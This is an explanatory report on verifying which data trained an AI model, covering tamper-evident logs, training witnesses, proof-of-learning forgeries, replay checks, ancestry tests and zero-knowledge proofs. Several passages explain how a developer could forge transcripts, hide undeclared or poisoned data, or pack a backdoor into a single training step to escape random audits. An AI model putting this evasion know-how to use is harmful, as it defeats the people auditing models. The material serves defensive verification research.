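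A SCITT log can store the hash of a confidential statement instead of the statement itself. Birkholz and colleagues warn that even then, the order of entries could reveal when a company built and signed things. A competitor might be able to use the log to follow the pace of a developer's training runs.

### Valid signatures on malicious files

In May 2026 attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a popular collection of web-programming tools. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that the TanStack files carried genuine signed records naming the correct source repository and build service. The records were accurate because the attackers had got their code into the project's real build process.

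Some reports described these as Level 3 records. According to SLSA, the platform reached only Level 2, and Level 3 isolation would have stopped this attack. SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but it concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted system can still produce records that pass the checks. Both runs that published malicious files had ended in failure, but this warning sign was outside the records, and standard verification tools don't check for it.

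SLSA also suggests having independent parties rebuild the software and compare the results. A large training run is harder to check this way because two runs rarely give identical weights. But a second organisation could rerun the filtering and tokenising and compare the output, which would reveal tampering in those steps.

### Platforms that write the record themselves

*AIBoMGen*, the Ghent University prototype mentioned earlier, has the training platform create the record rather than the developer. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model in a locked-down container. It then hashes the inputs and outputs, records the software environment and signs a bill of materials. The developer can't run code on the training machine, so it can't easily skip or falsify the record.

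Producing the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds whether the job was short or long. That was 3% of a 13-second training job and less than 0.2% of one that took almost four minutes. These tests used a single consumer graphics card and small datasets. Hashing 10 terabytes at 1 gigabyte per second would alone take nearly three hours, though many processors could share the work.

The platform's restrictions are a bigger problem than its speed. It supports only classification and regression with one software library, TensorFlow, and accepts no custom training code, so a developer of large language models could not use it as it stands. It also signs a record for a poisoned dataset if the files are in the right format.

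*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses protected hardware to allow more freedom. The system, built at Intel Labs, runs each step inside Intel's trusted execution environment and signs a record of it with a key generated there. Each record contains the hashes of its inputs' records, as in the chain above, and goes into a modified version of Rekor. Before a step uses an input, the system checks the input's history as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

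Training took up to 8% longer in preliminary tests, which covered only fine-tuning of two kinds of fairly small model. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge gaps in GPU attestation and exclude physical attacks. They also assume that the log's operator is honest, so a real deployment would need witnesses. *Atlas* shows that a developer can chain records automatically without rewriting its training software, but it does not yet show that this works for a large run.

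### A shared blockchain or an ordinary log

A blockchain is a log maintained by many computers, which use a shared rule to agree on each new entry, so no single operator can show different people different histories. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, lists blockchains among the defences against split views, along with witnesses and "gossip", in which users compare the roots they have received.

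For training records, an ordinary log with independent witnesses is usually better than a blockchain. Each entry on a public blockchain costs a fee and may take minutes to become final. A private blockchain shared by five companies protects against split views about as well as five witnesses would, but each company has to process every entry, while a witness only has to check and store the latest root.

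A blockchain makes more sense when the parties can't agree on any witnesses, as might happen between rival governments. Even then, they could keep the records in an ordinary log and put only its root on a public blockchain once a day. Spoczynski and colleagues similarly suggest keeping signatures and proofs on a shared ledger and the bulky data elsewhere.

### Stolen keys

A firm can keep its signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key. A thief then can't copy the key, but an intruder on the firm's network might still be able to use it. Sigstore's certificates expire quickly, which leaves little worth stealing afterwards, but attackers can instead target the account or system that requests them. The TanStack attackers didn't need a long-term key because they took a temporary login token from the build process while it was running.

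A log limits the damage from a stolen signing key. The firm can watch for entries it didn't make, and a verifier can still trust entries logged before the theft. If the firm has left an embarrassing record unchallenged in the log for a year, it is also harder for the firm to disown that record by claiming that a thief signed it.

Birkholz and colleagues say that a log operator whose own key is stolen can roll the log back to a point before the theft and continue with a new key. A dishonest operator could claim a theft as an excuse to remove entries, so developers should keep their receipts and witnesses should keep the old roots.

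### Deletion under privacy law

The GDPR gives people the right, in some circumstances, to have their personal data erased, but nobody can erase an entry from an append-only log. The firm should therefore publish only the root and keep the data in its own storage. If a forum user successfully requests the deletion of a thread, the firm can delete the text and keep its hash. The root stays the same, and the proofs for the other threads still work.

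The remaining hash could be personal data, because anyone can hash likely names or email addresses and look for a match. To prevent this, the firm can add a secret random value to each item before hashing it, and destroy that value along with the item. But an outsider would then be unable to compute where a book's hash would fall in a sorted tree, so the firm could no longer use the tree to show that a book is absent. Regulators might also disagree about whether the remaining hash is anonymous.

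Deletion can also hide evidence. A developer facing a lawsuit might erase a dataset and cite privacy law. Logging the date and legal reason for each deletion would show a court how much the developer deleted and when, though it would not recover the data.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could work out the private keys behind most of today's signatures and use them to forge old records. Hash functions such as SHA-256 should hold up much better, so only the signatures need replacing and not the trees. In August 2024 NIST published two standards for replacement signatures. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions.

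The new signatures are much larger. A common type of signature today takes 64 bytes, while ML-DSA needs at least 2,420 and SLH-DSA at least 7,856. The extra size makes no practical difference to a firm that signs one root for 10 terabytes of data, but it adds up in a public log with millions of signatures.

If the log's operator and witnesses sign the current root with the new method before the old signatures become forgeable, that root protects every earlier entry, so developers don't have to sign each old record again. SCITT's message format allows different signature methods, which should make the change easier. A record that may be needed as evidence in court decades from now could carry both new kinds of signature, in case researchers find a weakness in one.

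### False, missing and spare entries

Birkholz and colleagues stress that registering a statement proves only that its issuer made it, and that issuers can withhold other statements. A verifier can refuse to accept any dataset without a receipt, which gives the developer a reason to register the data it admits to using, but no reason to register data it doesn't disclose.

A developer could also register two data lists before training and later reveal whichever looks better. To prevent this, a verifier could require one identifier for each training run and reject any run that has two lists and no explanation. SCITT has a field for grouping statements about the same item, but the developer chooses what to put in it and could register the second list under another name.

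Even a single complete and truthful list doesn't prove that the weights came from the listed data. The firm could prepare the batches in record D, log them correctly, train on other data and sign the resulting model. Every hash and signature would still be valid, because none of them depends on the computation that produced the weights.

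## How can a verifier check that the recorded data produced the model?

A verifier has to connect the recorded data to the model's weights to catch a developer that logs one dataset and trains on another. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem proof of training data. The developer hands over a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The verifier then runs tests that will very probably pass an honest transcript and fail a false one.

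A dishonest developer could invent checkpoints that the listed data would never produce. It could also search for a second dataset that produces the same final weights, so that the false transcript is consistent. The tests have to catch both kinds of forgery, even if the developer has a lot of computing power to use on them.

A verifier could repeat the whole training run, but Choi and colleagues point out that a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audited. The repeated run also wouldn't produce exactly the same weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU divides each large sum among thousands of threads, and different models of GPU divide it differently. *Optimistic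 Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that software settings can force a consistent order on one type of GPU but not between types such as Nvidia's V100 and H100. Over a long run, the rounding differences can grow until two models with similar accuracy make very different predictions.

Practical methods therefore check only part of the run and tolerate small differences. Choi and colleagues accept that these methods will almost certainly miss a change to just a few data points.

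### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

The idea of rerunning parts of a training record comes from Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*. They mainly wanted to show who had trained a model, in case someone stole it. The developer saves a checkpoint every so many steps, along with the data used in between and settings such as the learning rate. The verifier picks some of these intervals, reruns them and accepts each one if

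distance(recorded checkpoint, rerun checkpoint) ≤ ε

where ε is large enough to allow for rounding differences. A thief has only the final weights and would have to make up the rest. The scheme was supposed to make this at least as expensive as honest training, a premise that *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) re-examined.

Forgery was possible because the scheme left the forger too many choices. A forger could pick "random" starting weights that were already close to the final ones, or invent or reorder training examples so that each update moved the weights in the desired direction. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses replacing some data points with others that produce almost the same updates, which would let a developer swap a disputed book out of the record. The tolerance also helps a forger. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) note in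 *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a distance reduces an enormous list of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints may fall within the limit.

In 2024, Chang, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* that the weakness in schemes based on retraining was still unfixed. They also broke a newer scheme that relied only on statistics of the checkpoints. Their replacement chooses the most credible of several people who claim to have trained a model, so it is more useful for settling ownership disputes than for finding out what the training data was.

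Proving which data trained a model is also harder than proving who owns the model. A model thief wants to avoid the cost of training, but a developer hiding a dataset has already paid it and may be willing to pay again.

### Fixing the order and testing the model's memory

Choi and colleagues' first defence is to take away the developer's choice of starting weights and data order. Before training, the developer hashes every data point and computes a seed:

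seed = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₐ) || r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the data points, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses so that it can run more than one experiment. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one letter of one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the whole order, so the developer can't tailor the data to the weights. Choi and colleagues argue, without a full proof, that finding a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints would take an infeasible number of guesses.

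This method would suit some real training runs better than others. The Apertus 1.5 team froze its list of datasets before each stage, so it could have computed a new seed for each one, as the method allows. But the model started from the finished weights of an earlier model, so the verifier would also need a transcript of the earlier model's training run. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist until the model generates it during training.

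The second defence is to rerun selected segments of training, as in proof-of-learning, but measure the error relative to how far the weights moved. If the recorded and rerun weights each moved 10 units from the previous checkpoint and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. This test is the most reliable but takes the most compute, so Choi and colleagues added one that takes little compute to help decide which segments to rerun.

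The cheap test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a data point d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the average loss on text kept out of training is 3.20 at two successive checkpoints, while the loss on a particular passage falls from 3.18 to 3.05. Memorisation of the passage, measured as how far its loss is below the average, has risen from 0.02 to 0.15, which suggests the model was trained on it between the two checkpoints.

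A single passage is weak evidence because the values are noisy, so the verifier samples many passages from each segment. It then counts how many rose by more than the median for the whole dataset. If the recorded order were false, about half would. If 560 out of 1,000 did, the odds of getting a count that high by chance would be about 1 in 10,000.

### What the tests caught on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 checkpoints. They also used public checkpoints from Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia is a family of research models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. On average, memorisation of each segment of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. The pattern was clearer in larger models but seemed weaker near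 the end of training, when the updates are small.

They then forged transcripts in several ways. In one, they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of having memorized the data listed before the join. A forger can hide the jump by inserting artificial checkpoints between the two runs, but those showed no sign of having memorized their supposed data either. The tests could also detect when the developer had skipped part of a segment, even as little as 5% of it.

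Running these tests on 1% of the data costs about 1.3% of the original training computation. The verifier measures the loss on four samples, each the size of 1% of the data, and measuring a loss takes about a third as much work as training on the same text:

4 × 1% × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

That figure leaves out retraining. With 18 segments, rerunning just one would add more than 5%.

The memory test is seriously limited because the verifier can't test for passages it doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind or 5% more in the form of computer code, the memory test didn't detect it. The extra text did make the weights move unusually far, and rerunning the segment exposed it. But a developer could hide the unusual movement by leaving out some declared text at the same time. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest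 addition to a few segments and can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

### A witness for every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to close this gap by recording every update as it happens. Their attesting program runs alongside the training software on the developer's machines and builds a signed chain of records that anyone can check later.

1. Before training, the program records a hash of the starting weights, a hash of the compiled code for one update, and a random number for this run only.
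2. Before each update, it hashes the batch of data and takes fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser state.
3. After the update, it takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
4. It derives a random-looking number from these records and a secret of its own. In about 1% of cases, the number tells it to rerun the update and compare the results.
5. It signs the record together with the hash of the previous one, then replaces its signing key.

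Because step 4 depends on the completed record, the developer can't find out which updates the program will rerun until it is too late to change them. The program reruns them on the same hardware seconds or minutes later, so rounding differences are much less of a problem than for an outside verifier. Liu and Sharma also measure the size of the update code, since a developer could otherwise hide training data in it.

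Hashing billions of weights after every update would be too slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by a much narrower fixed matrix and hashes the result. Suppose one row of weights is (3, 4) and the fixed matrix has a single column, (0.6, 0.8). The projection is

3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5

Changing either weight alone changes the answer. The row (4, 3.25) also gives 5, but the forger had to change both weights. In general, with *l* columns, a change that leaves the projection the same must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in every row it touches. A forger can therefore avoid changing the fingerprint only by making broad changes, which are easier to find by checking weights at random. The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, so Liu and Sharma tested separately how rounding affects the fingerprint.

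The program stores a secure hash of each batch of data and a quick hash of every fixed-length passage. A verifier can then look up a passage from a book, even if the developer split the book across several files. If the hash is missing, the declared data didn't include that exact passage. Unlike the sorted Merkle tree in the previous section, this method works for part of a book. Neither method would find a paraphrase.

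Liu and Sharma tested models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. Training the largest on two H100 GPUs took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more GPU memory. The verifier can read the chain as it arrives, using one CPU core and a constant amount of memory. These requirements are low enough for academic projects, but large runs use thousands of GPUs, and nobody has yet shown that the overhead stays this low at that scale.

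Liu and Sharma substituted, added and removed training text, and the system detected the changes almost every time when they were at least as large as those in published poisoning attacks. They also tried to train a finished 100-million-weight model to behave differently on chosen text while keeping its fingerprint the same, but the fingerprint check detected every altered version they reported.

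### How many altered steps a random check catches

If the program reruns each update with probability p, and a rerun always exposes an altered update, the chance of catching a developer that alters k updates is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Altered updates | Chance of detection, rerunning 1% | Chance of detection, rerunning 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

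The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 300 altered updates are as easy to catch in a run of a million updates as in a run of a thousand.

In the reported tests, Liu and Sharma spread their changes uniformly through the run, which is the easiest case for a random check. An attacker would concentrate the changes instead. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a simple backdoor. If each document has 1,000 tokens, they total 250,000 tokens, about half of one batch in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run. The check would have a 92% chance of detecting the poisoning if the documents were scattered over 250 updates, but a 1% chance if they were packed into a single update. Souly and colleagues scattered their documents, so their result doesn't show that a single concentrated dose would work as well. Still, the claim of "near-certain" detection applies to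 spread-out changes and gives no assurance against a backdoor planted in a handful of steps.

Rerunning 10% of the updates would help, but it would multiply the compute needed for reruns by roughly ten. It might be better to use the same compute to rerun every update in short stages, such as a final fine-tuning of a thousand steps, and only a sample of the updates in long stages.

The formula also assumes that a rerun always detects a discrepancy. That assumption is reasonable for undeclared data if the optimiser keeps running totals, as Adam does, because different data would change those totals and the program compares them in full. Liu and Sharma prove a much weaker guarantee for a change that affects only the weights and is designed to leave the fingerprint unchanged, because detection then depends on checking one randomly chosen weight.

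A developer could also keep restarting training until a run passes by chance. Liu and Sharma estimate that this would take 100 full attempts on average, but the formula for k altered updates gives 1/(1 − p)ᵏ. That is about 20 attempts for 300 altered updates, 3 for 100 and barely more than 1 for a single update. Their rules count an abandoned run as a failure, so the verifier has to register every run before it starts and fail any that the developer abandons.

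### Could the developer forge the witness?

All of this depends on the security of the attesting program, because it does the reruns and the verifier sees only its signed results. Someone who extracted the program's secrets could forge a flawless chain for a run that never took place.

Liu and Sharma's mathematical proof assumes a program whose execution the verifier can check cryptographically. To keep the overhead low, the working version instead uses white-box cryptography, which hides the keys in deliberately scrambled software. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't imitate this program, copy its code out or modify it unnoticed. This is a strong assumption, because the developer controls the training script, the memory and the storage. The program also runs in the same Python process as the developer's code, protected by what Liu and Sharma call a "best-effort" seal.

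There is little evidence for the assumption. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running Moonshot's Kimi K3 model and asked it to produce a valid but false record. It failed after eight hours. They call this a minimal exercise and don't claim that the software is secure against every attack. A developer with a billion-dollar model to protect could have experts and stronger AI systems try for months. The system protects well against careless records and casual cheating, for example on a public leaderboard of research models, which is what Liu and Sharma built it for. A regulator facing a hostile developer would want the attesting program to run inside protected hardware or be backed by a cryptographic proof.

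The system also takes the starting weights as given. The verifier receives a copy, but nobody can tell by looking at billions of numbers what an earlier training run put into them.

### Checking a run on different hardware

If an outside party does the rerunning, nobody has to trust a program on the developer's machines, but rounding differences become a problem again. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) handles them by measuring how large they get when nobody cheats. In its setting, a company pays a contractor to fine-tune a model. Before the job, someone runs the same training steps on several types of GPU and compares the gradients, the numbers that determine how each weight should change. The largest differences, multiplied by three for safety, become the limit on acceptable differences.

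The contractor trains the model, saves checkpoints at regular intervals (for example, every 2,000 steps), and publishes a Merkle root of the checkpoints on a blockchain. A random draw selects the intervals to check only after the root is published. Each committee member reruns those intervals and computes gradients at their own endpoint and at the contractor's. The members compare the whole spread of differences, from smallest to largest, because a single average could hide a large change to a few weights.

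Su and colleagues tested the method on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, using ten types of GPU. Even without the safety factor, the limit wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps. It detected every interval in which the contractor skipped a tenth of a batch, reused old updates, calculated at lower precision or altered the input.

They also tested an attacker who knew the limit and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limit allowed. With no check, the attack changed 86% of the targeted answers in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. It changed none under OVIG and all of them under a distance check like the one in proof-of-learning, with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. The memory test did no better than no check, but Su and colleagues used it without the retraining that Choi and colleagues pair it with, so they did not test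 the full method.

These success rates apply only to intervals that the committee opens. In the recommended set-up for a million-step run, it opens 25 of the 500 intervals, so a contractor that cheats in only one has a 95% chance of escaping detection. Su and colleagues make up for this with a deposit that the contractor loses if caught. In their example, a deposit of about $493 is enough when the committee checks 5% of the run, and about $2,436 when it checks 1%. A deposit makes sense for a contractor tempted to save on GPU time, but no practical amount would deter a government that wanted a backdoor in a rival's model.

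Checking 5% of the run added 14.3% to the total computation, and saving a checkpoint only every 2,000 steps cut storage from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. These figures are for fine-tuning about 25 million of the model's weights. Checkpoints for full training would be far larger.

Another approach is to remove the rounding differences. The developer records how it rounded its calculations, and a verifier with a different GPU rounds them the same way. The results should then match exactly, so the verifier doesn't have to allow a margin of error that a forger could exploit. But Su and colleagues estimate that this takes 4.75 times as much verification work as OVIG and about 1,150 times as much storage.

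### Testing a model's ancestry without its records

Sometimes the party under suspicion kept no transcript or won't share it. Statistics can still show whether its model descends from a known one.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the same fading memory as Choi and colleagues. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has reused but on which traces of the older writing remain. A model likewise remembers the later parts of its training slightly better than the earlier parts, and some of this pattern survives when somebody else fine-tunes it. The original developer takes a random sample of its training texts and computes

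ρ(log-probability that the suspect model gives each text, position of the text in training)

where ρ is the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. If the developer shuffled its data and the suspect model is unrelated, any correlation is pure chance. It is therefore possible to calculate an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that strong between unrelated models. Subtracting the log-probability from a third, unrelated model removes some of the noise, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.

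The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 would turn up by chance about 16% of the time over 10,000 texts, but less than once in 10²² times over a million. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and got p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, so evading the test this way makes the model much worse.

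If the developer can see only text that the suspect model wrote, the simpler version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another version can work with a few hundred, but the developer has to repeat the last part of its own model's training several times on reshuffled data.

The test also found an error in a published record. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, which researchers often use to study training, was trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that it matched the training order of the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The error seems to have been unintentional, and they could detect it only because the order of both datasets was public.

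*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models are related using their weights, without any training data. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units whose numbering is arbitrary and fixed by the random starting weights. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, units with the same number tend to match, whereas the pairing looks random if the models are unrelated.

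Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same design and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the related models had trained on another 750 billion tokens after splitting from its parent. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Meta's Llama 2. A government that has paid for a national model "trained from scratch" could use this test to check whether it started from someone else's weights.

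A cheat could defeat the basic version by renumbering the units, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that compares two sets of signals within each layer, since any renumbering has to affect both in the same way. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but it still detected a related model after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

Neither test can show that a list of training data is complete. A model trained on every declared text plus a secret collection would still have the expected correlation with the declared order. Zhu and colleagues use "independent" to mean only that two models began from separate random weights, so a model trained entirely on another model's answers would count as independent, even if it had inherited that model's hidden traits.

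## Can this be proved without revealing the data or the model?

Most of the checks in the previous section require the developer to hand over data, code or checkpoints, and it may have good reasons to refuse. Its data mixture and weights are trade secrets, and every copy it gives to a verifier is another that someone could steal. Patients may have agreed to let a hospital's partner train on their records, but not to let anyone else read them. A publisher that licenses its archive for training may forbid the developer from sharing it.

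There are two main ways to check a run without revealing the data or the model. A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics to convince the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In attested training, protected hardware does the training and signs a record of what went in and what came out. Attested training is already practical for small jobs, but the verifier has to trust the chipmakers and whoever guards the machine. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust, but proving every step of a large run still takes far too much computation.

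### Turning a training step into a proof

The developer begins by publishing commitments to its dataset and starting weights. It then writes each training step as equations. Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w × x for an input x, and the correct answer is y. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step is

prediction: p = w × x

error: e = p − y

gradient: g = e × x

new weight: w′ = w − 0.1 × g

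If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 7, then p = 6, e = −1, g = −2 and w′ = 3.2. The developer keeps these numbers secret and proves only that it knows numbers that satisfy all four equations and match the commitments.

For a model with 7 billion weights reading 2,048 tokens, just making the predictions takes about 10¹³ multiplications. Checking each one would be as much work as repeating the step, so proof systems use random tests that a false result almost always fails. For example, to test a claim that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives matrix C, the verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. Take

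A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), C = (19 22 / 43 50), r = (1, 2)

where the slash separates the rows. Then Br = (17, 23), and both A(Br) and Cr equal (63, 143). If the developer had put 51 in place of 50, Cr would be (63, 145) and the test would fail. For large matrices this takes far less work than multiplying A by B again. A zero-knowledge system runs tests like this on disguised values, so the verifier learns only whether they passed.

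Finally, the developer folds the proofs together. Each new proof covers one more step and shows that the proof of the earlier steps was valid and ended with the weights the new step starts from. The verifier then has to check only the last proof. In the system Akgül and colleagues built for fine-tuning, this proof is about 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 0.2 seconds to check.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, because the verifier has to know which equations to check. The procedure is often a trade secret too.

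### Progress since 2023

*zkDL* (2023) presented the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training, for image networks with tens of millions of weights. It uses a special proof for ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because proof systems handle addition and multiplication well but have no direct way to express "if negative". *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) added folding, so the developer doesn't have to fix the number of training steps in advance. Its system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network.

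In October 2025, Akgül and colleagues reported 17 to 31 seconds per step for fine-tuning a language model on 2,048 tokens. Their system leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, which greatly reduces how much has to be proved. It also replaces the usual arithmetic with approximations that are easier to prove. The approximations raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

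That speed is hard to compare with other systems' because Akgül and colleagues do not report the model's size, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in a survey of proof costs in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The largest model in any training proof they list has 13 billion weights. VeriLoRA, the system used for that proof, also trains only an adapter, and its published timings are for single steps. Each step took between 2 and 4 minutes to prove for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. VeriLoRA's developers say this is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

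Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA themselves on a model with 7 billion weights and measured slowdowns of 5,000 to 11,100 times. The higher figure looks too pessimistic, because it implies that an ordinary step takes 0.023 seconds, when computing the predictions alone would take the same GPU about 0.09 seconds at top speed. The comparison may therefore have left out part of the model, and the developers' figure of 1,000 times is more plausible.

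Even if proving a training run took only 1,000 times as long as the training itself, a month-long run would take about 80 years to prove on the same hardware. Splitting the work across more machines would be faster but would cost just as much. A full training run is also harder to prove than training an adapter because it changes every weight.

Much of the overhead comes from the size of the numbers. Training mostly uses 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems need numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one step of the 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and a single GPU can manage it only because the software handles one layer at a time. Special chips could help, and some designs speed up particular operations by hundreds of times. But only three of the 20 accelerators in the survey were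 tested on neural networks, all of them image networks.

A proof can also be valid without establishing what the verifier needs to know. Xia and colleagues examined one public program for proving that a model had produced an answer. They found that it still accepted the proof after someone changed the model's weights, because the code never tied the weights to the claim. A verifier therefore needs experts to review the proving software as well as the proof.

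Some researchers avoid proving the training steps. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead proves that the finished model is close to the best possible fit to the committed dataset. This makes most sense for simple models with one best fit, whereas large language models can perform equally well with very different weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of training, and the main calculations for one audit of a 13-billion-parameter model took about two minutes. But a model trained on secret extra data could reach the same score, so this proof provides little evidence about the training data's chain of custody.

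### A proposal for the largest runs

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that the computational overhead comes from how researchers have used these proofs, not from the proofs themselves. Existing systems try to prove every operation. They also convert the model to exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs did. In the proposed design, the developer commits to its intermediate results during training and later proves random samples of the GPUs' actual arithmetic.

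1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a description of the training procedure. The description stays secret.
2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the committed procedure.
3. During the run, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. The developer publishes these in a chain of hashes.
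4. A separate device hashes the data passing between servers, so that the developer can't invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened.
5. The auditor chooses random steps and values to check. The developer reruns those calculations from stored weights and proves that the results match the published roots.

The matrix test described earlier would reject correctly computed GPU results, because A(Br) and Cr would round differently. Peigné and colleagues therefore propose checking individual entries of each result, reproducing the GPU's rounding exactly. With 4,605 random entries, the chance of missing an error that affects 1% of them is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 1 in 10²⁰. For an error that affects only 0.1%, it rises to about 1 in 100.

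This makes the design much better at catching large deviations than small ones. If a developer secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, checking the inputs of seven random steps would expose it 99% of the time. If it used only 10% more data, the same detection rate would require checking 49 steps. Like replay checks, these input checks would usually miss poisoned documents packed into a single step.

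Peigné and colleagues estimate the cost for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Training would cost 2–10% more, or 2 to 10 million dollars on a 100-million-dollar run. Most of this would come from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order, so that the developer can reproduce the results exactly. On a 7-billion model with eight H100s, that slowed training by 1.6–8.2%, with the largest slowdown for long texts. Proving one full step would require about 2.6 × 10¹³ small equations. At an assumed billion per second on 1,024 GPUs, this would take

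2.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁹ = 26,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

The auditor would ask for only a few full steps and thousands of smaller checks, at a total cost of about $326,000.

### What the proposal needs

The developer would need storage for recent weights, at about 81 terabytes for every 100 steps, and a way to observe the network. It would not need new AI chips, which Peigné and colleagues say would take six to ten years to design and deploy. The strongest option for observing the network is a device that the auditor owns and installs on the cables. It would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second, and nobody has yet built one with an open design that outsiders can check. A weaker option is a programmable network card that attests to its own software. Such cards already exist, but the auditor would have to trust their manufacturer. Neither option can observe traffic between GPUs inside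 the same server.

The most important missing piece is a proof of the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates how each weight should change. Nobody has yet produced one for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. The first target is a model with 1 million weights, about 400,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to redesign the protocol if they met a fundamental obstacle to this proof.

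They list 12 other open problems. One is that hardware faults would silently corrupt perhaps 100 to 1,000 calculations in a run of this size, and an auditor would have to distinguish these errors from cheating. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models are now mixture-of-experts models trained with reinforcement learning.

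The estimate of a working prototype within about 36 months therefore seems optimistic. The paper's table describes its figures for large models as targets, not measurements. Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*. *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (Manifund, 2026), a request by one of the paper's authors to fund follow-up work, says the most likely failure is that no protocol will be both secure and affordable. Still, the proposal makes a good case that sampling could cut the cost enormously, and it sets out experiments to test whether the rest works.

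### Training inside protected hardware

The second route requires trusting the hardware but has much lower overhead. An early system, Laminator, ran the whole job inside an Intel trusted execution environment and signed hashes of the data, the settings and the finished model. It worked only for small classifiers on an ordinary processor. In January 2026, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues) extended the idea to language models by combining a protected virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU in confidential mode.

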